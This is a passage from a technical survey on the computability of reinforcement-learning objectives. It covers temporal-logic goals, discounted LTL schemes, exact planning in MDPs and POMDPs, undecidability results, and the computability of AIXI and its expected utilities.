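An objective that scores a trajectory by its lowest reward is a graded version of a safety goal. For example, if water tiles give a reward of 0 and all other tiles give 1, the lowest reward is the score for "never touch water". The objective is computable from above, because a program can print the lowest reward so far, which never rises and converges to the score. It is not continuous, because a trajectory that has earned 1 at every step so far could still earn 0 at the next.

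Obligations are limit-computable. A program runs the approximations for the guarantee and safety parts side by side and combines their current answers. Each part changes its answer at most once, so the combined answer for a formula with k parts changes at most k times. Even with this bound, the program usually cannot determine whether its current answer is final.

### Goals that stay open for ever

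"Keep returning to base" is harder because whether a trajectory satisfies it doesn't depend on any finite prefix. Whether a robot has visited base a thousand times or not at all, it may or may not go on to visit infinitely often. "Eventually always" is also independent of every finite prefix. Objectives of this kind are not even limit-computable.

Suppose that after every prefix, one continuation leads to a score of 1 and another leads to a score of 0. Suppose also that some program prints approximations that converge to the score on every trajectory. Then we can build a trajectory on which it fails:

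1. Follow a continuation that leads to a score of 1 until the program prints a number above 2/3. It must do so at some point, because its output on that continuation converges to 1.
2. Switch to a continuation that leads to a score of 0 until the program prints a number below 1/3.
3. Switch back, and repeat for ever.

On the resulting trajectory, the program's output rises above 2/3 and falls below 1/3 infinitely often, so it does not converge. This holds however fast the program runs and whatever knowledge is built into it. Recurrence and persistence goals like these need one limit inside another. For example, the score for "at base at least n times" is computable from below for each n, and the score for "at base infinitely often" is the limit of those scores as n grows.

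The same argument applies to the long-run average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the first n add up to s. If every later reward is 0, the running average after k more steps is s/(n + k), which tends to 0 as k grows. If every later reward is 1, the average is (s + k)/(n + k), which tends to 1. So a prefix of any length is compatible with both the lowest and the highest possible score.

The score here is the lower limit of the running average, because on some trajectories the running average does not converge. Those trajectories make the second limit necessary. When the running average does converge, a program can print it, and the program's output converges to the score. The construction above defeats every program only because it can produce trajectories on which the running average does not converge.

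The goals used in verification are normally not computable by any program that must state its error. The documentation for Spot, a software library for temporal logic, classifies 55 LTL patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. Counting each pattern in its most precise class, 37 are safety goals, 12 recurrence, two obligation, two reactivity, one guarantee and one persistence. None is finitary, so none is computable. Verification can still use them because it usually starts from a description of the system and does not have to judge a single trajectory as it unfolds.

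### Discounted versions of temporal logic

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL as a compromise between LTL and discounted reward. Its temporal operators expire with probability θ at each step. (Littman and colleagues use μ for the probability of surviving in their worked example and of expiring in their general construction.) "Eventually" requires success before the operator expires, and "always" requires the condition to hold only until then. Yang and colleagues score a fixed trajectory by the probability that it satisfies the formula, with only the expiries random.

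Suppose the formula has a single operator and steps are numbered from 0. A robot that first reaches the flag at step n scores (1 − θ)ⁿ for "eventually goal", which is the probability that the operator survives n chances to expire. A robot that first touches water at step n scores 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ for "always dry". With θ = 0.01, reaching the flag at step 100 scores 0.37, while staying dry for 500 steps and then walking into the water scores 0.993. Earlier success and later failure therefore score higher under geometric LTL, whereas timing makes no difference under ordinary LTL.

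Formulas with several operators need a more general argument. Let q be the product of all their expiry probabilities, which is the probability that every operator expires at a given step. Once that happens, later steps cannot affect the formula's truth. The probability that it has not happened within H steps is (1 − q)^H, so two trajectories that agree for H steps have scores within (1 − q)^H of each other. A program can compute the score by listing every pattern of expiries over H steps, for a chosen H, and adding up the probabilities of the patterns that establish that the formula is true.

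The published proof that geometric LTL is computable checks the operators one at a time but omits "next", which Yang and colleagues allow and Littman and colleagues' original language lacks. With "next", an inner operator can start one step after everything has expired and then stay open. Waiting for a run of consecutive steps at which every operator expires can repair the proof, if the run is one step longer than the number of nested "next" operators. The probability that no such run has occurred still falls exponentially, so geometric LTL is also computable with "next".

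The bound is often far from tight. For F goal ∧ G ¬water with θ = 0.1 for both operators, q is 0.01, and the bound gives 459 steps for a precision of 0.01. In fact 51 steps are enough, because this formula is settled once both operators have expired, even at different times, and the probability that at least one has not expired after H steps is at most 2 × 0.9^H. Even with 51 steps there are 2¹⁰² patterns of expiries to list, so the general method is useful only as a proof. Littman and colleagues instead combine the formula with the environment in a single MDP. For their example task, in which an agent must reach a red tile without touching blue and then go to a green one, a grid with 25 states becomes an MDP with 98. This gives the value of a policy, which a planner needs, without scoring any trajectory.

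Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary LTL formula and discount progress towards satisfying it. They first translate the formula into a finite automaton that reads the trajectory. Some of the automaton's states are marked as accepting, and the trajectory satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic except for one optional jump, which represents a guess about the future. For "eventually always up", the guess is that the pendulum will never fall again.

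The score uses two discount factors, γ_B and γ. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Each visit to any other state earns no reward and multiplies all later rewards by γ. If the automaton can jump, the score is the highest total reward over all choices of jump.

Bozkurt and colleagues show that the total always lies between 0 and 1. After H steps, the discounts multiply the remaining total by at most max(γ, γ_B)^H, so later steps can add no more than that. Only finitely many choices of jump are possible within H steps, so a program can try them all and keep the highest total. The objective is therefore computable.

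But the horizon can be very long. Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. With these values, a precision of 0.01 requires 460,515 steps. Their simulated robots ran for 100 steps at a time in one experiment and 1,000 in the other. The learning algorithm can use such short runs because it adds an estimate of the later score at every step.

With these settings, a trajectory that visits an accepting state at every tenth step, starting with the first, scores 0.991. One that makes 100 visits and then stops can score as much as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, although it violates the formula. Moving γ_B closer to 1 lowers the second score, but γ must approach 1 even faster, so that each step without a visit loses little value to discounting compared with the reward for a visit. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that in this limit, the value of a policy in a finite MDP tends to its probability of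 satisfying the formula.

The scores of individual trajectories cannot all converge in the same way, because "infinitely often" would then be the limit of a sequence of computable scores, and so limit-computable, which it is not. Convergence fails on trajectories where the waits between visits grow without limit. The proof avoids these trajectories because it covers policies that use only the current state of the environment and the automaton, and the average wait under such policies is finite.

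Yang and colleagues write that their proof also applies to several similar schemes, including one that Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues published in 2019. That is doubtful for Hahn's scheme as Bozkurt and colleagues describe it, in which each visit to an accepting state has a small probability of ending the run in success, and time between visits doesn't reduce the score. A trajectory with no visits so far can still score 0 if it never makes one, or 1 if it goes on to make infinitely many. Without an added discount for waiting, the objective is therefore discontinuous and only computable from below, like "eventually".

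### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that discount factors, rewards and expiry probabilities are fractions. Every noncomputable objective in the table is also discontinuous, except the sum weighted by halting machines, which exists only as a counterexample.

| Objective | Continuous? | Computable? | If not, which weaker grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon reward | Yes | Yes | |
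| Discounted reward | Yes | Yes | |
| Reward machine | Yes | Yes | |
| Finitary LTL, such as "within 15 steps" | Yes | Yes | |
| Geometric LTL | Yes | Yes | |
| Bozkurt and colleagues' discounted LTL | Yes | Yes | |
| Discounted reward weighted by halting machines (rewards of 0 or more) | Yes | No | Computable from below |
| Eventually p | No | No | Computable from below |
| Always p | No | No | Computable from above |
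| Lowest reward ever met | No | No | Computable from above |
| Eventually p and always q | No | No | Limit-computable |
| Infinitely often p | No | No | Two nested limits |
| Eventually always p | No | No | Two nested limits |
| Long-run average (lower limit) | No | No | Two nested limits |

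## Finding the best policy when the environment is known

A planner is given the states, actions and transition probabilities, so it can calculate how likely each prefix is before the robot moves. It can then find a policy as close to optimal as desired for any computable objective. It can also find an exactly optimal policy for some objectives that no program can compute, such as "keep returning to base".

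### Working backwards from the horizon

Suppose that a finite MDP has computable transition probabilities and that a program computes the objective. Then for any ε, an algorithm can compute the optimal value to within ε and find an ε-optimal policy.

Let n be large enough that 2 × 2⁻ⁿ ≤ ε. The search described earlier finds an H such that the scoring program always returns qₙ without reading past step H. Let q(u) be the number the program returns on a prefix u of length H. Every trajectory that begins with u scores within 2⁻ⁿ of q(u), so replacing the true score with q(u) changes any policy's value by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

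With this replacement, the value of a policy π is a finite sum over prefixes,

Σᵤ P_π(u) · q(u),

where P_π(u) is the product of the action and transition probabilities along u. A program can therefore approximate the value of any computable policy.

To find a good policy, the algorithm arranges the histories in a tree and works backwards from the end. When only the last action remains, the best choice after a history h is the action a with the highest q(h, a). Call that highest number W(h). For a shorter history h that ends in state s, let

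W(h) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · W(h, a, s′).

Choosing at random cannot do better, since an average of several actions' values never exceeds the highest. At the root of the tree, W(s₀) is the optimal value for the replaced scores, so it is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true optimal value. The policy that always takes the maximising action is optimal for the replaced scores. Going back to the true scores can lower its value by at most 2⁻ⁿ and raise any other policy's value by at most 2⁻ⁿ, so this policy is ε-optimal, whatever it does after step H.

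If the transition probabilities are fractions, the arithmetic is exact. If they are computable real numbers, the algorithm replaces them with nearby fractions. If the errors in each list of next-state probabilities add up to at most η, the errors in the probabilities of the H-step prefixes add up to at most Hη. If every score has absolute value at most B, each policy's value then changes by at most BHη, and the algorithm can make this bound as small as needed by using closer fractions.

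Yang and colleagues turn the same tree into an ordinary MDP whose states are histories. The agent's only reward is the approximate score, which it receives at step H. They use this construction for learning, but it works equally well for planning. The environment doesn't need the Markov property, because the tree already records the whole past. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the discounted case for any computable environment with finitely many actions and observations, even if the probabilities depend on the whole history.

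### A worked example

Suppose a robot should pick up exactly one parcel. At each step it either waits or tries to pick one up, which works with probability 0.8. The next state shows whether it picked up a parcel, missed or waited. A trajectory scores 0.9 if exactly one of the first two actions picks up a parcel. Discounted rewards for later steps add between 0 and 0.1.

For ε = 0.1, the algorithm can replace the later rewards with their midpoint, 0.05. Each trajectory then scores either 0.95 or 0.05, which is within 0.05 of its true score. The result of the second action appears only in the third state, so the horizon is three steps, but the third action doesn't affect this approximate score. The algorithm therefore has to choose only the first two actions, and it starts with the second.

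| After the first action | Value of trying | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up a parcel | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Missed or waited | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.05 |

The robot should wait if it has a parcel and try if it does not. Trying first is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.914, while waiting first is worth 0.77, so the robot should try first and try again only if it misses. The true optimal value lies between 0.864 and 0.964, and this policy's value is within 0.1 of it.

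For longer horizons the tree becomes enormous. Discounted reward with γ = 0.9 and a precision of 0.01 requires a horizon of 66 steps, and the grid with 20 tiles and five actions has 10¹³² sequences of that length. With discounted reward, the best way to continue depends only on the current tile and the number of steps left, so the algorithm can merge all histories that share both. This leaves 66 × 20 = 1,320 numbers to compute. A reward machine with three internal states triples this to 3,960. An arbitrary computable objective may not allow any merging.

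### Why the exact best action can be uncomputable

The algorithm finds a nearly best action at each step. Finding an exactly best one can require deciding whether two real numbers are equal, which no program can do in general. A programmer who knows which action is best in a particular case can write it into the program, but an environment can present infinitely many such cases.

For example, suppose the environment flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and let i be the number of tails. The robot then presses a left or a right button. If Turing machine i halts after t steps, the robot scores 2⁻ⁱ⁻ᵗ for pressing left when the output is 0, or for pressing right when the output is 1. Everything else scores 0. The environment needs only a few states, and the objective is computable because, for a precision of 2⁻ⁿ, a program can stop reading after n tails and run machine i for at most n steps.

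Every i has a positive probability, so an optimal policy must press left whenever machine i outputs 0 and right whenever it outputs 1. No program can do this for every i. If one could, we could build a machine that runs the program on the machine's own number and outputs 1 if the program presses left and 0 if it presses right. The program would then press the wrong button for that machine. But an ε-optimal policy is easy to compute. It runs machine i for a fixed number of steps and presses left if the machine has not halted by then.

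*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that, for discounted reward in a known computable environment, an ε-optimal policy is always computable and an optimal one is at least limit-computable. In the button example, a program can recommend left and switch to right if the machine later halts with output 1, but there is no general way to tell whether the current recommendation is final.

If a finite MDP's probabilities, rewards and discount factor are rational numbers, ties are not a problem, because a program can compare rational numbers exactly. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that algorithms can compute optimal policies for both discounted and average reward in polynomial time.

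### When a best policy exists

An optimal policy may exist without being computable, as in the coin example. For some objectives, none exists at all.

A continuous objective always has an optimal policy. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the optimal value. Each policy assigns action probabilities to every history, and there are countably many histories. We can select a subsequence along which the probabilities at the first history converge, then a further subsequence along which those at the second history also converge, and so on. Taking one policy from each stage gives a sequence that converges at every history to a limiting policy. (In other words, the space of policies is compact.) Because the objective is continuous, the action probabilities at finitely many histories determine a policy's value to any desired precision. The values therefore converge to the value of the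 limiting policy, which must be optimal.

A weaker condition, upper semicontinuity, is enough. An objective is upper semicontinuous if, for every trajectory w and every ε > 0, w has a prefix such that no trajectory sharing it scores more than ε above w. Trajectories sharing the prefix can still score far below w. "Never touch water" meets this condition, because a trajectory that stays dry has the highest possible score and one that touches water scores 0 whatever happens next. Every objective that is computable from above also meets it, because any upper bound that a program prints after reading a prefix applies to every trajectory with that prefix.

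The proof replaces the objective κ with a sequence of continuous ones:

1. Let κₙ(w) be the highest score, or the supremum if there is no highest, among trajectories that share the first n steps of w. It depends on only n steps, so it is continuous. It is never below κ(w), and upper semicontinuity means that it falls to κ(w) as n grows.
2. Take policies whose values under κ approach the optimal value V*, and select a sequence that converges to a policy π, as before.
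3. Under κₙ, each of these policies has at least its value under κ. Since κₙ is continuous, π has a value of at least V* under κₙ.
4. This holds for every n. As n grows, the value of π under κₙ falls to its value under κ, which is therefore at least V*.

If an objective has an upward jump, there may be no best policy. Suppose that a robot can press a button once, that pressing it at time t scores 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and that never pressing it scores 0. Pressing at time 7 scores more than 0.99, and later presses score arbitrarily close to 1. But every outcome scores less than 1, so no policy has a value of 1, even if it chooses the time at random.

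Waiting always looks better in this example. At any time t, pressing now gives 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, while waiting still allows a score arbitrarily close to 1. A robot that always takes the action with the higher optimal value therefore waits forever and scores 0, the lowest possible score. Some writers call this a procrastination paradox. An ε-optimal policy avoids it by committing to press at a particular time.

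Discounting also restores a best policy, but it changes the objective. Suppose pressing at time t scores 0.9ᵗ(1 − 2⁻ᵗ). This score approaches 0 as t grows, and never pressing scores 0, so the objective is continuous. The robot does best by pressing at time 3, which scores about 0.64, compared with 0.61 at time 2 and 0.62 at time 4.

Upper semicontinuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. "Reach the goal" has the same kind of upward jump as the button, because arriving very late scores 1 and never arriving scores 0, but every finite MDP still has an optimal policy for it.

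### Exact solutions for non-computable objectives

A planner can find the best policy because it needs only the probability of reaching the goal, not a score for any individual trajectory. In a finite MDP, that probability depends only on the current state.

Consider a robot in an MDP with three states, start, base and ditch. Once it reaches base or the ditch, it stays there. At start it has three actions:

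- Stride takes it to base with probability 0.7 and to the ditch with probability 0.3.
- Creep takes it to base with probability 0.2 and to the ditch with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves it at start.
- Wait leaves it at start.

Let v be the highest probability of reaching base from start. No action can give a higher probability than v, so

v ≥ 0.7, v ≥ 0.2 + 0.75v and v ≥ v.

The middle condition simplifies to v ≥ 0.8, and the smallest number that satisfies all three conditions is 0.8. This is the optimal value, which the robot achieves by creeping until it leaves start. The general method has one unknown per state and one inequality per state-action pair. It sets the goal's value to 1, requires the other values to be at least 0, and minimises their sum. This is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time when the probabilities are fractions. *Approximating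 the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 paper by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis for this approach.

The program has to minimise because the wait action makes every number from 0.8 to 1 a solution of v = max(0.7, 0.2 + 0.75v, v). Even with the right value, waiting ties with creeping, since waiting once leaves the value unchanged. A robot that always breaks the tie by waiting never reaches base. The planner must therefore check the transition graph and choose, among the tied actions, ones that lead towards the goal.

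Solving for "infinitely often" relies more on the graph. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008) defines an end component as a set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever while returning it to every state in the set. In the example, {start}, {base} and {ditch} are end components. Under any policy, the states that the robot visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, because if it takes an action in some state infinitely often, it also reaches, infinitely often, every next state that has positive probability.

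To maximise the probability of returning to base infinitely often, a planner finds the end components that contain base and maximises the probability of reaching one of them. Once inside, the robot can choose at random among the actions that keep it there, and it will visit every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. In the example, the value is again 0.8. If the robot instead had to go back to start after each visit to base, no end component would contain base, because each new trip would risk the ditch. The probability of making n visits would be at most 0.8ⁿ, so the value of visiting base infinitely often would be 0, even though the value of reaching it once would still be 0.8.

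"Eventually always dry" works the same way, except that the end component must contain only dry states. For other LTL goals, the planner must combine the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula, then look for end components in the combined graph. The automaton can be much larger than the formula, but the calculation is fast once the combined graph is available. For a goal of the form "infinitely often", *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) gives an algorithm that finds every state from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, in time proportional to the square of the number of states.

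The long-run average also depends only on where the robot ends up. Within an end component, the robot can get from any state to any other in finite time, and a finite number of steps does not affect the average, so the best average is the same from every state in the component. Suppose each step earns 1 at base, 0 in the ditch, and 0.3 while waiting at start. Waiting forever gives an average of 0.3 and creeping gives an expected average of 0.8, so the robot should creep. If waiting earned 0.9, it should wait forever. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) describes reachability as a special case of this problem, which one linear program can solve.

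Knowing the environment makes up for not being able to see the future, but it doesn't help with some non-computable objectives, such as the discounted reward that counts step i only if Turing machine i halts. An environment with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step has only one policy and one trajectory. The policy's value is the trajectory's score, which no program can compute.

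The exact methods also require knowing which transitions have probability zero. Suppose a robot moves from the start to the goal with probability p at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 if p is positive and 0 if p is zero. A program that receives only increasingly accurate approximations to p cannot always determine whether p is zero. This problem doesn't arise when the probabilities are given as exact fractions, but it does when an agent has to estimate p from experience.

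### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the state is hidden. After each action the agent receives an observation, and its policy can use only the actions and observations so far.

The cut-off argument still works for computable objectives. Within H steps there are finitely many histories of actions and observations, so there are finitely many deterministic policies. An algorithm can calculate the value of each, and can therefore approximate the optimal value for discounted reward to any precision. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the difficulty is doing this for large problems.

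Some exact questions about planning are undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent that sees nothing has a plan that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They started from a known result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether some word leads to acceptance with a probability above the threshold. The result extends to planning because a word is much like a plan for an agent that sees nothing, with each letter as an action. Madani and colleagues proved similar results for discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward and the avoidance of bad states.

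For discounted reward, the difficulty again arises when the optimal value equals the threshold, because approximations can then never settle the comparison. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in POMDPs where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. An algorithm can confirm that the discounted value exceeds a threshold whenever this is true, but no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

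For undiscounted objectives, even approximation can be impossible. The abstract of the 1999 paper extends its results to approximation for all objectives, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) limits this to undiscounted ones. The later version is right, since the cut-off argument gives approximations for discounted reward.

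When the objective is to reach a target in a POMDP, an algorithm can compute the best probability of arriving within n steps for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities rise to the optimal value, so the value is computable from below, but in general no algorithm can tell how close they are to it. Fijalkow and colleagues report that no algorithm can decide whether the value is above 2/3 or below 1/3. An estimate accurate to within 1/6 would settle that question, so no algorithm can always produce one, and they state that even accuracy to within 1/3 is impossible. They link results of this kind to the agent's inability to tell which end component it is in. Avoiding bad states is easier, and they cite a 2025 result that the value for this objective can be approximated in every POMDP.

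Threshold problems remain undecidable when the agent is limited to finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that the undecidability proofs are for reachability objectives, for which finite-memory policies already suffice.

Researchers have had more success by restricting how much information the agent can lose. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which, with probability 1, the agent can work out the current state at infinitely many steps. For these, an algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves "infinitely often" or "eventually always" with probability 1. The algorithm tracks only which states are possible, not how likely each one is.

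This method fails when the agent must visit one state infinitely often and another only finitely often. In an example from Belly and colleagues, the agent plays in rounds. In round n, it waits until it has seen the same signal n times in a row before acting, which reduces its chance of a mistake to 2⁻ⁿ. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent makes only finitely many mistakes. A policy with finite memory cannot keep lengthening its wait, so its chance of a mistake never falls below some fixed level. Belly and colleagues prove that whether a successful policy exists is undecidable for goals of this kind. The question becomes decidable for every LTL goal under the stronger condition that every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Deciding it then takes exponential time in the worst case, compared with polynomial time when the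 agent sees the state.

Those results concern success with probability 1. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) instead studies the optimal value of the long-run average. It shows that exponential time is enough for one part of the calculation, which is finding the best average an agent can achieve while keeping its set of possible states within an end component.

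Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the reachability value can be approximated to any precision if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent learns the state, it never loses track of it. In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it as often as it likes before opening one. The sounds are unreliable evidence, but the tiger doesn't move, so the evidence accumulates. Their algorithm explores the possible histories while maintaining a lower and an upper bound on the value, and in such POMDPs the two bounds always converge.

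## Agents that must consider every computable environment (2000–2025)

An agent that knows its environment can approximate the value of a policy for any computable objective. If it knows only that its environment is computable, it has to average that value over all computable environments. Even when the objective is easy to compute, there may be no program that computes this average to a known precision, and for some objectives the average does not exist.

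### AIXI

The standard model of an agent that must consider every computable environment is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence, but notes that neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. A trajectory is now an infinite sequence of actions and percepts, and a history is a prefix of one. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

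1. List every program that could be the environment. Such a program reads actions and generates percepts, possibly at random.
2. Give each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability that ν gives to the percepts so far, so that environments that predicted badly count for less.
4. Use the weighted mixture to calculate the expected discounted reward that follows each action, assuming the best choices later.
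5. Take the action with the highest expectation.

If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both predict the history perfectly, the 10-bit program counts eight times as much. Ray Solomonoff published this method of prediction in 1964.

Discounted reward is a computable objective with a known horizon, but the list of programs causes trouble. Some programs eventually stop producing percepts yet run forever, and no algorithm can identify these in general. Suppose that after some history a program prints one percept with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.3, and otherwise gets stuck. Its predictions then add up to only 0.8. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows such shortfalls, so the probabilities of all one-step continuations of a history may add up to less than the probability of the history itself. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure because many of its components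 are.

The mixture is computable from below. A program can run all the candidate environments in parallel and add to its estimate whenever one of them produces the given history. AIXI also needs the probability of the next percept given the history, which is a ratio of two mixture probabilities. As the estimates of both rise, their ratio can go up or down, so the ratio is only limit-computable.

### When the expectation does not exist

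An average over infinitely many environments may also fail to converge. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for a simple case in which the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and is considering a new input k. The theorem has three conditions:

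- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the tests.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the function's code. The probability itself need not be computable.
- The utility U of an output is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded computable function.

The series for the expected utility of k then does not converge. Every unbounded computable utility meets the last condition, even one that grows as slowly as the number of digits in the output.

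The proof uses a function B, where B(j) is the largest number that any of the programs numbered 0 to j prints on input k, ignoring those that never halt. For any computable function f, B(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j. De Blanc turns each program n into a hypothesis that agrees with all the tests. On input k, this hypothesis runs program n and then outputs a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number program n printed.

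The code for each hypothesis can be computed from n, so a program can also compute a number q(j) such that every valid hypothesis built from programs 0 to j has a probability of at least 1/q(j). But B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j. Each time it does, the hypothesis built from the program that printed B(j) contributes a term whose absolute value is at least B(j)/q(j), which is more than 1. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

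If the utility never exceeds C in absolute value, the terms add up to at most C times the total probability, so the expectation exists. A computable utility therefore has convergent expectations under these conditions if and only if it is bounded. With finitely many actions and percepts, computable objectives on trajectories are always bounded, because a prefix of some fixed length determines the objective to within 1, and there are only finitely many prefixes of that length.

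*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to agents that act forever and score the infinite sequence of percepts, where a percept may be any natural number. The utility need not be computable, as long as a program can find prefixes that guarantee arbitrarily high scores. One such objective is "the number of steps before the flag first appears, or 0 if it never does". Under this objective, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so it cannot be used to rank policies.

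The simplest remedy de Blanc suggests is a bounded utility. Others are to consider fewer environments, to let utility depend on something other than percepts, or to use an uncomputable utility. As an example of the last, de Blanc proposes the length of the shortest program that generates the percepts, and states that its expectation is finite. The sample prior in the 2009 paper gives program number i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Under that prior the statement is true, because the percepts from program i need a description at most about as long as i written in binary. But under AIXI's weights the expected length is infinite. Those weights are at least a constant times any computable distribution over whole numbers, and some computable distributions have infinite entropy, so no code can describe their outcomes with a finite average length.

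### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2017) argue in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that a theoretical solution to the problem of learning is useless if no ordinary program can approximate it. They therefore require an ideal agent to be limit-computable, which is the most an ordinary machine can achieve when the agent is not computable.

They place agents in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. A program halts if there is a step at which it stops, so the question of whether it halts needs only "there is". The question of whether it halts on every input also needs "for every", because there must be such a step for every input. No limit-computable procedure can answer that second question for all programs. A halting oracle is one that solves the halting problem.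 The table gives their upper bounds for discounted reward.

| What the agent believes | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| One known computable environment that never stops | Limit-computable | Computable |
| One known environment, computable only from below | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI's mixture | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |

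The table relies on the value of each action being limit-computable for AIXI. Exact optimality is a level harder because of ties. If two actions are equally good, the order of their estimated values may keep changing forever, and then a program that always chooses the action with the higher estimate never settles on one. A program can avoid this by switching only when another action's estimate leads by some fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every switch improves the true value by at least some minimum amount, so the switching stops. If the margins shrink fast enough from step to step, the total loss over the agent's lifetime stays below ε.

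AIXI is not computable, whichever universal Turing machine defines its weights. If it were, one could write an environment that simulates AIXI, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, so the value it expects would fall towards 0 and eventually below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the environment simulates it correctly.

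Accepting an ε-optimal policy does not make AIXI computable either. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that, after a signal encoding a number n, offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives 1 forever if program n halts, but otherwise the environment stops. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment so much weight that the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of optimal therefore solves the halting problem.

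The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the theorems only partly support this. They establish it for an older definition of AIXI's value, with a suitable universal machine. They also establish that an optimal policy need not be limit-computable when the agent knows its environment but can compute it only from below. Under the newer definition, the proved bounds don't settle whether AIXI is limit-computable, and the answer depends on how often ties occur.

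The older definition ignores rewards in histories that end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent using the older definition chooses the second action. The ε-optimal policies under this definition can also be a level harder to compute, because ignoring the histories that end requires knowing which ones continue forever. Leike and Hutter therefore prefer the newer definition, which counts every reward the agent receives.

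Restricting the environments removes much of the difficulty. Katayama shows that if every candidate is a program that always produces its next percept, then a program can compute the value of each action to any precision, counting rewards up to a finite horizon. The remaining difficulty is that two actions may have equal value, but adding small random amounts to the weights prevents such ties with probability 1.

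Researchers have also tried enlarging the class of environments. AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) favour a variant whose environments can query a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that may themselves query it. This variant is no harder to compute than its environments. One such oracle is limit-computable, so a randomised version of the agent is too.

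### Replacing reward with any continuous objective

AIXI can pursue only discounted reward. Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* describes an earlier proposal to score the whole sequence of actions and observations instead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises this so that the agent can maximise the expectation of any continuous utility function on histories.

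If the agent's beliefs allow for histories that end, the function must also cover finite histories. Continuity then requires that stopping after a very long time score almost the same as continuing forever along the same path. An optimal policy exists by the compactness argument given earlier for continuous objectives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had used that argument for discounted reward in *Time Consistent Discounting*. It works for semimeasures because two policies that agree for long enough still have nearly equal values.

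It remains to decide what the missing probability means, and there are two main readings.

### Death or ignorance

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the history really ends, which writers on AIXI describe as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The value of a policy is then the ordinary expectation of a utility function that scores finite histories as well as infinite ones.

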